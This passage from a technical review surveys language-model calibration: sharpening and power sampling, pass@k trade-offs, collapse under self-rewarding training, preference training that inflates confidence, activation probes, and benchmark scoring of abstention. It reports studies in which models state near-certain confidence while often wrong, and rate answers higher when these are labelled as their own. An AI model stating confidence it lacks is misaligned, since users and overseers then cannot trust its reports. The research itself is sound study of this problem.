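In one closely examined setting, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct response from 0.433 to 0.464. But the strongest wrong answer gained even more, so the correct answer's average lead over it fell from 0.132 to −0.072. Sharpening would therefore have made a single sample more likely to be correct, even though it made the vote less accurate.

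Part of the damage comes from applying the same $\alpha$ to every question. Yang and colleagues show that, for $\alpha$ slightly above 1, the distance between the new and old distributions is about

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\alpha \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\text{Var}\bigl[\log p(y)\bigr]$$

An exponent of 4 has little effect when all responses to a question are about equally likely, but when their likelihoods vary widely, it can give one of eight responses nearly all the weight, so that response effectively decides the vote. The proposed remedy ranks the responses to each question by likelihood and caps the extra weight of the top ones. It beat the plain vote in five of nine settings, tied in one, and lost in the other three by no more than about a point.

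### Fewer chances to be right

Some systems can check answers, for instance by running a program against tests. For them, what matters is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, while the accuracy of a single sample is pass@1. If a sample is correct with probability $P(x)$ on question $x$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[1 - (1 - P(x))^k\bigr]$$

Sharpening can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose it raises $P$ from 0.6 to 0.9 on an easy question and lowers it from 0.2 to 0.02 on a hard one. Average pass@1 rises from 0.40 to 0.46, but average pass@16 falls from 0.99 to 0.64, because the chance of solving the hard question within sixteen tries drops from 0.97 to 0.28. In the calibrated example with three answers, pass@10 falls from 0.97 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.91 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.75 at $\alpha = 4$, and 0.50 as $\alpha \to \infty$.

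Talwar and colleagues measured how sharpening affects pass@k on MATH500, using the models they had trained to match the power distribution. Strong sharpening lowered pass@k, as expected. But at $\alpha = 1.5$ and large $k$, pass@k was higher than without sharpening. They suggest that mild sharpening brings out solutions that the model can produce but seldom samples. Questions where accuracy first rises with $\alpha$ and then falls would produce this pattern, since removing scattered errors makes a rare correct solution more likely to be sampled.

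Karan and Du report a better result for strong sharpening. On MATH500, their sampler at $\alpha = 4$ had a higher pass@k than the base model for small $k$ and matched it for large $k$, while GRPO's pass@k levelled off early. The two findings may be compatible, because ten rewriting attempts per block may not be enough to reach the power distribution. Separate runs could then end with different outputs and keep some of the variety that exact sampling would lose. The experiments also used different models, so incomplete convergence is only one possible explanation for the difference.

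Ordinary fine-tuning can cause the same problem. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that pass@k for large $k$ got worse the longer a model was trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems with the usual cross-entropy loss, and attributes this to overconfidence.

The researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability of its greedy response. On new problems, they found that many answers were highly confident but only some of those were correct. More sampling does little to help such a model when it is wrong. If a wrong response has a probability of 0.9, a hundred samples will almost certainly include a different response. If it has a probability of 0.999, the chance is less than 10%.

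### Training a model on its own certainty

Developers can also build sharpening into a model's parameters. The first section gave the ideal result of reward-based training as $p_{\text{old}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled. If the reward $r$ is the model's own log-probability for the response, this becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

which, as Tomihari and Sato point out, is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, one round of training squares the probabilities. If each round starts from the result of the last, the exponents multiply, and three rounds reach $\alpha = 8$.

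Training towards a fixed amount of sharpening seems to work well. Tomihari and Sato drew power samples for 500 mathematics problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them without checking whether the samples were correct. Accuracy on MATH500 with ordinary sampling rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. At a low temperature, the trained model reached 72.2%, about the same as the 71.4% from power sampling with the original model, and it needed far less compute to run. *Sharpen Without Search* reports gains of up to 23 points on the same test from a related method.

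Other methods keep rewarding the model for its current certainty, with no fixed stopping point. The self-certainty reward measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, on average over the response. Another reward goes to every response that agrees with the majority of the model's own samples. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse the majority reward in detail. If $m$ is the probability of the majority answer, one ideal update changes it to

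$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - m}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three updates. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

Accuracy rose and then fell in experiments that trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority reward. At first the model did about as well as, and sometimes better than, a copy trained on the true answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy on three contest benchmarks fell. Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, but didn't prevent it.

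The other rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding self-certainty led to a slow decline, as the majority reward did. Rewarding the raw probability of a response led to very short answers, the same problem Talwar and colleagues ran into. Rewarding low entropy per token led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems to see whether training corrected its mistakes. On 22 of them, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. On two it switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and on one it switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

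Accuracy stayed stable over 600 steps when the model trained on 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more. The model also improved on other contest problems after training on 32 problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong, so the early gains can't come only from reinforcing correct answers to the training problems. One explanation, which He and colleagues mention from earlier work, is that models first learn to present their answers in the right format. They also suggest that sharpening on one problem carries over to others, where the model's majority answer may be right.

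The time to collapse varied between models. With the majority reward, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200, while a Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also improved more from reinforcement learning with true answers. He et al. therefore propose the time to collapse as a test, needing no answer key, of how well a model's confidence tracks correctness.

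## What instruction tuning and preference training do to confidence

Post-training usually makes a language model more accurate and more overconfident. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers measure the model's confidence in each option by the probability it assigns to that option's letter.

### How well calibrated base models are

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the probabilities the largest models gave to options closely matched how often those options were correct. This held for the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many researchers, and for MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the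 prompt included a few solved examples.

The result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration got much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They also asked the model whether a proposed answer was true or false, and used the probability of "True", or P(True), as its confidence. P(True) was well calibrated for answer options from the tests but less reliable for answers the model had generated itself, where it mostly stayed near 50% unless the prompt included solved examples.

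"GPT-4 Technical Report" (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. The comparison covers only multiple-choice questions and doesn't separate the stages of post-training.

The error of 0.074 comes from a plot that includes all four options for each question, not just the one the model prefers, so it can be small even when the model is very overconfident. A model that is completely certain every time and right on 86% of questions, about GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU, has an ECE of 0.14 if only its chosen answers count and 0.07 if all four options count.

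### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to open-ended questions. They measured confidence by how much 50 answers, sampled at temperature 1, agreed in meaning. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Small models did as well as large ones, in contrast to the multiple-choice results. (*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* also suggested that scale helps on multiple choice: *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, against 55% for GPT-3.5.)

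Nakkiran and colleagues apply the earlier argument for a small $\delta$ to whole answers to explain why training on tokens would calibrate a model's confidence in meanings. If a model is 70% confident in its top answers but only 60% of them are right, it can lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by some factor $s$ below 1 and renormalising. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

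A language model has to make such an adjustment one token at a time. It would need to multiply the probability of each possible next token by $1 + (s - 1)\,g$, where $g$ is the chance that a response continuing with that token gives the top answer. The right $s$ also depends on the model's overall confidence in that answer, so the network must work out how likely it is to give each answer before it writes anything. This is easy when the question asks for the capital of France, but hard when it is a mathematics problem that takes many steps.

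Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that step-by-step reasoning would spoil a base model's calibration, and on mathematics it did, making the models underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often led the others by only a small margin. In another test, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answer distributions it predicted well were also better calibrated.

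The explanation still rests on the assumption that pretraining makes every improvement of this kind that the network can easily learn. It also requires the test questions to resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on questions about common misconceptions, where human text often repeats the wrong answer.

Their theory gives no guarantee for training that does not minimise log loss. Many of the post-trained models they tested were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after instruction tuning, and one after both instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The instruction-tuned version's calibration stayed fairly close to the base model's, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests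 that preference training is the main cause of the miscalibration, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

### Separating the training from the chat format

Chatbots differ from base models in format as well as training. A chat template adds markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the two changes separately on MMLU, using base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The table averages the paper's ECEs across the six models.

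| Signal | Base model | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training added 13.1 points of calibration error on letter probabilities and the template added another 2.7, so the template explains only a small part of the increase. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and by a further 1.1 with the template.

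Models varied widely around these averages. With the template, Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.11, while Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.42. The Gemma model answered 58% of questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.42 means its confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer.

For the other three signals, the researchers asked each model about all four options in turn. Three-quarters of those options were wrong, so the errors measured for these signals are not directly comparable with those for letter probabilities. The researchers call the training step "instruction tuning", but the released chat models had also gone through preference training or reinforcement learning, and the study can't separate the effects of these stages.

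### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

One proposed cause of the overconfidence is that preference training concentrates probability on a single preferred response. The ideal solution in the first section, $p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a share $s$ of raters prefer response A to response B. In the usual model of rater choices, the difference between their rewards is $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, which gives

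$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(A)}{p_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(A)}{p_{\text{old}}(B)} \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the two responses start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer A. With $\beta = 1$, A ends up with 60% of the probability the two responses share. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, the odds in favor of A become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so A ends up with 98%.

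This is harmless if a narrow majority of raters reliably picks the true answer. If the majority is right only 60% of the time, the model becomes badly overconfident. Even with $\beta = 1$, the model's probabilities would reflect how often raters prefer an answer rather than how often it is true.

### Rewards for confident wording

Preference training can also change the confidence that a model states in words. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, scores responses with a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people prefer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour confident wording. They took pairs of better and worse responses, added a random confidence score to each one, and compared the rewards. The reward models consistently gave the same response a higher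 reward when its confidence score was 7 to 10 than when it was 0 to 3, whether the response was good or bad.

The training results support this explanation less clearly than the reward tests do. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but with Llama 3 8B it lowered the ECE of stated confidence in nine of their twelve comparisons. ECE seems to have fallen mainly because accuracy rose. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 1 both before and after PPO, so the model was still stating close to 100% confidence almost every time.

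A variant of the experiment tests the proposed cause more directly. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts included no request for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias towards high scores could have only an indirect effect. When the researchers requested a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the biased reward model, ECE was higher than under ordinary PPO in nine of twelve comparisons.

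They tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of such rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Training therefore rewards high confidence on responses that score above average and penalizes it on those that score below. On a test of common sense, Llama 3 8B's ECE was 0.05 with this method, compared with 0.17 under ordinary PPO. AUROC, which measures discrimination, stayed at 0.58, so the stated confidence was closer to the model's accuracy on average but no better at distinguishing correct answers from errors.

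Because the adjustment is linear in $s$, a model that maximised it perfectly would state a confidence of 1 whenever it expected an above-average reward and 0 whenever it expected a below-average one. The adjustment isn't a proper scoring rule, so it gives the model no incentive to state 0.7 when that is the right figure.

### Likelihood against reward

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trace miscalibration to the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning, the method behind instruction tuning, minimises log loss, as pretraining does. But reinforcement learning keeps adding probability to any response with even a slight advantage in reward, and DPO keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Nothing in either method stops this when the probabilities match the rate of correct answers.

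To test this, they trained the chat version of Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data and measured its confidence on seven tests. GRPO is the form of reinforcement learning described in the previous section.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

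GRPO and DPO both lowered the model's ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO lowered its AUROC. According to the abstract, however, both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised training can repair calibration than that reward-based training destroys it.

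The supervised result also has a simpler explanation than the general theory. The training data included questions about whether a given answer was correct, and four of the seven tests had definite labels to learn. The model was therefore trained, under a proper scoring rule, to make the same judgements that the researchers later measured.

### More confidence in answers marked as its own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another source of overconfidence in post-trained models, which report higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. They put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with the verbal scale. The paper's summary gives the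 increase as "up to 26%", but that is close to an average over models. On the verbal scale, the difference was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and less than 3 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Kadavath and colleagues had pointed out that a language model normally has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's. The chat template provides one, and post-training gives the model many examples in which the assistant's turn contains a good answer. This could explain the effect, but the experiment doesn't test its cause.

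The researchers supplied the "own" answers by placing each of the four options in the assistant's turn, so the test shows the effect of labeling an answer as the model's own, not of the model having produced it.

One simple proposed remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This lowered expected calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how the model was asked. But three-quarters of the answers in the test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would have improved calibration. The gain might be smaller for the answers a model actually gives, since more of those are right.

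### Whether the uncertainty is lost or badly reported

If post-training only rescaled a model's probabilities, a user with access to them could reverse the change. Kadavath and colleagues tried this with a preference-trained model that looked badly miscalibrated, and raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. On a question with two options, that temperature lowers 99% confidence to 86%. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature can't correct.

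In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. All were miscalibrated, but the models that did well tended to assign lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones. The more accurate a model was, the better its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, but accuracy had no relation to calibration error. A small set of labelled questions was enough to choose a useful probability threshold below which a model should abstain.

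Temperature scaling cannot change a probability that the software reports as exactly 1. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found such probabilities on 22.7% of MMLU questions for GPT-4o and 45.7% for the smaller GPT-4o Mini. With a fitted correction, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8% on every benchmark. A correction can set the confidence of all the answers reported as certain to their average accuracy, but it cannot show which are wrong, so anyone who sees only the reported probabilities loses some discrimination.

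A model's internal activations may also contain information about how likely it is to be right, even when its stated confidence is poorly calibrated. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked Qwen2.5-7B each question 50 times to measure how often it was right, and trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) to predict that rate. The predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

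Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. Using the internal estimate to adjust the stated confidence improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The main measurements come from a base model, so post-training can't have created this gap, though it may widen it. Perpendicular probe weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because two probes can use entirely different activations and still make similar predictions if those activations rise and fall together.

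Other papers report different amounts of extra information in the activations. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples, 0.721 for P(True) and 0.674 for stated confidence. With one 7-billion-parameter model, however, the probe reached only 0.669. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports gains of only 0.002 to 0.06 from adding activations to signals available from the output.

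A probe can also succeed by detecting something already visible in the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the answer's text detected errors at least as well as activations did. The paper did find hidden information in the activations on a more tightly controlled task, judging whether an ant following directions on a grid would end up at a given position. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the model's output. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe found almost nothing.

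In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the best predictor of whether a model would fail on a question was how often five other models failed on it, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. P(True) scored 0.72 to 0.84, and a probe of the model's activations scored 0.58 to 0.72. Much of what looks like a model's private knowledge of its limits may therefore be a general sense of which questions are hard, though that sense is still useful for catching errors. P(True) seems worth trying before a probe, since it scored higher and doesn't require access to activations.

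### Whether stated confidence carries any signal

Most chatbot users see neither token probabilities nor activations, so the confidence a chatbot states matters most to them. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that percentages stated by ChatGPT and GPT-4 were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, even after a temperature correction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six newer open models and found that stated percentages had about twice the calibration error of P(True). The results may differ partly because the earlier study asked for confidence in the answer a model gave, while the later one also asked about wrong options.

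In some experiments, a model's stated confidence says almost nothing about whether its answer is correct. In Leng and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, the AUROC of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence was between 0.50 and 0.52 both before and after ordinary PPO, which is hardly better than chance. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six commercial and open models three handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each one to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. In five of the six models, stated confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%.

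Lee's test shows that stated confidence can fail completely when a misleading cue makes the wrong answer seem obvious. It used only three texts, chosen because their style suggests the wrong age, so it can't show how common the problem is. The AUROC of 0.674 on reasoning problems is a fairer guide to ordinary use. It means that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about two times in three. In some models, then, stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but less than a user would expect from a chatbot that reports "95%".

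### What users gain, and what it costs

Very little of the benefit of post-training seems to require overconfidence. Sharpening alone can't change which option on a test is most probable, so the 3.7-point accuracy gain that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured must come from changes in how the models rank the options. Larger accuracy gains also didn't always come with larger increases in calibration error. Without the template, Llama 3.1 8B gained 6 points of accuracy and its ECE rose by 0.05, while Qwen3 4B gained 2 points and its ECE rose by 0.20.

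The same is true of following instructions and holding a conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation scored out of 10, ordinary PPO raised Llama 3 8B from 7.34 to 8.00. With the two remedies for overconfidence, the model scored 8.05 and 7.87. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical requests, ordinary PPO raised the score from 10.0 to 14.6, and the remedies raised it to 14.1 and 13.7. The remedies' scores were close to those of ordinary PPO, and one was slightly higher on MT-Bench, so at most a small part of the improvement depended on overstated confidence.

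Concentrating probability helps a user who receives a single sampled response. It makes generative calibration somewhat worse, but the operator can still report a corrected confidence.

Xie and colleagues show how poor calibration limits a system that has to act on its confidence. They had Qwen3-4B answer trivia questions from memory and look up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. With the original chat model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from just 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model searched on 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got by searching every time.

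## When guessing pays and when saying "I don't know" pays

A model can give a wrong answer because it overrates its chance of being right, or because it answers even though its confidence is low. Only the first is a calibration error. If a model is right 40% of the time when it is 40% confident, its confidence needs no correction. Whether it should answer depends on how wrong answers are scored. Suppose a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer also earns none, answering earns 0.4 points on average, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, answering earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the model should say "I don't know".

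### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs $L$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects to earn $p - (1-p)L$ by answering. This is above zero when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The table shows the threshold $t$ for four penalties, with the average score from answering at four levels of $p$.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | $p = 0.40$ | $p = 0.60$ | $p = 0.80$ | $p = 0.95$ |
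|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −5.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

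Overconfidence changes the decision only when the threshold lies between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. It should answer at $L = 1$ and abstain at $L = 9$, and it does both. At $L = 3$, it answers when it should abstain and loses an average of 0.6 points per question. An underconfident model makes the opposite mistake. If it is 60% confident and right 80% of the time, it abstains at $L = 3$ and misses out on an average of 0.2 points per question.

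Good abstention also requires discrimination. Compare two calibrated models that each get 60 of 100 questions right. One is 60% confident on every question, while the other is 90% confident on half of them and 30% on the rest. Without a penalty, both score 60. At $L = 1$, the first answers everything and scores 20, while the second answers only the questions it is 90% sure of and scores 40. At $L = 3$, the first does best by abstaining on every question, which scores 0, and the second scores 30.

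Kalai and colleagues call it "behavioral calibration" when a model abstains whenever its confidence is below the stated threshold. An evaluator can test this without asking the model how confident it is. If a model answers some questions at a threshold of 0.5 but declines them at 0.75, it should get between 50% and 75% of those questions right.

### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Most benchmarks count an abstention as a wrong answer, which amounts to $L = 0$. Guessing is then the best policy whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

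Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. That one, WildBench, has AI graders score responses to real user requests out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a hallucination. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that reduces hallucination by abstaining can look like a step backwards. (Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive during training.)

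Results from two small OpenAI models show that accuracy can be misleading. Kalai and colleagues tested o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without extra instructions, then told the models to always give their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
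| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it made nearly four times as many errors. Deducting a tenth of a point per error would reverse that ranking. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the plain questions was due to caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

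The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini abstained on questions it was more likely to get wrong. When instructed to guess, it answered about 62% of all the questions in addition to those it had already answered, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. About 9% of the extra guesses were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. Even so, 43% is below the threshold for $L = 1$, so under that penalty GPT-5-mini would have scored higher by never answering.

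### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues tested open-rubric scoring, in which the model is told the penalty in advance, on SimpleQA with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They asked whether the scores would make a developer want to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination.

In this method, the model answers the question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. When the question states that errors carry no penalty, abstaining has no advantage, so the model picks the better of its two answers.

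Each cell in the table shows the average score without the check, followed by the score with it. At $L = 0$, the score is accuracy.

| Model | Rule not stated, $L = 0$ | Rule not stated, $L = 1$ | Rule stated, $L = 0$ | Rule stated, $L = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
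| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, by 3 to 13 points. With the rule stated, it raised every score.

The notes to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, explain that the two columns without a stated rule score the same answers in two ways, so subtracting one score from the other gives the error rate. The check cut errors from about 28% to 9% for Gemini, 44% to 14% for GPT-5 (listed as GPT-5.2 in the notes), 47% to 15% for Grok and 30% to 20% for Claude. Between a fifth and a third of the answers it withheld would have been correct. The check therefore lowers scores when errors carry no penalty, but raises them for all four models once the penalty is a little over half a point per error.

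These figures suggest that the penalty itself matters more than whether the model is told about it. At $L = 1$, the check improved all four scores even when the models were not told the rule. The reversal at $L = 0$ came partly from a change of method, since the check no longer abstained. Stating the rule lets a model adapt. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the plain questions, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told to guess. At $L = 1$, stating the rule raised every model's score, with or without the check.

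Kalai and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison of the four models, because they used default settings and did not adjust for cost. They also concede that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. Sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining also provides no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

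### Overconfident, or answering anyway

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at $L = 3$, and fewer than 90% at $L = 9$.

Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. With one exception, the models did abstain more as the threshold rose. But a negative score doesn't show why a model answered too often. It may have been 80% confident and right only 60% of the time, or 60% confident and failed to apply the rule. Better calibration would help only in the first case.

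The experiment offers some evidence for the second explanation. At $L = 1$ with the rule stated, adding the check still raised scores by 3 to 12 points, so the models were answering questions on which a second attempt often produced a conflicting answer. The models didn't make full use of these signs of uncertainty when they answered only once.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures both knowledge and the tendency to guess. The firm introduced the latest version in October 2026 and says it drops questions that were public or had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table gives the "hallucination rate" of five recent models. The October figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and the November figures from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence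 Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. As *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* explains, the rate divides wrong answers by all responses that are not correct, including refusals:

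$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

If a model gets two-thirds of the questions right and has a rate of 59%, it gives about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions.

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a model with a lower rate can still make more false statements. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, 6 wrong, and abstains on 4, while another gets 20 right, 40 wrong, and abstains on 40. The first has a rate of 60% and the second 50%, but the second makes almost seven times as many errors. In one snapshot of Artificial Analysis's results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however little it knows.

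The rate is more informative when two models are about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its successor's was 38 points lower. Their accuracy was 56% and 55% respectively, according to Artificial Analysis. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 39 per 100 questions to about 22, while correct answers fell by about one.

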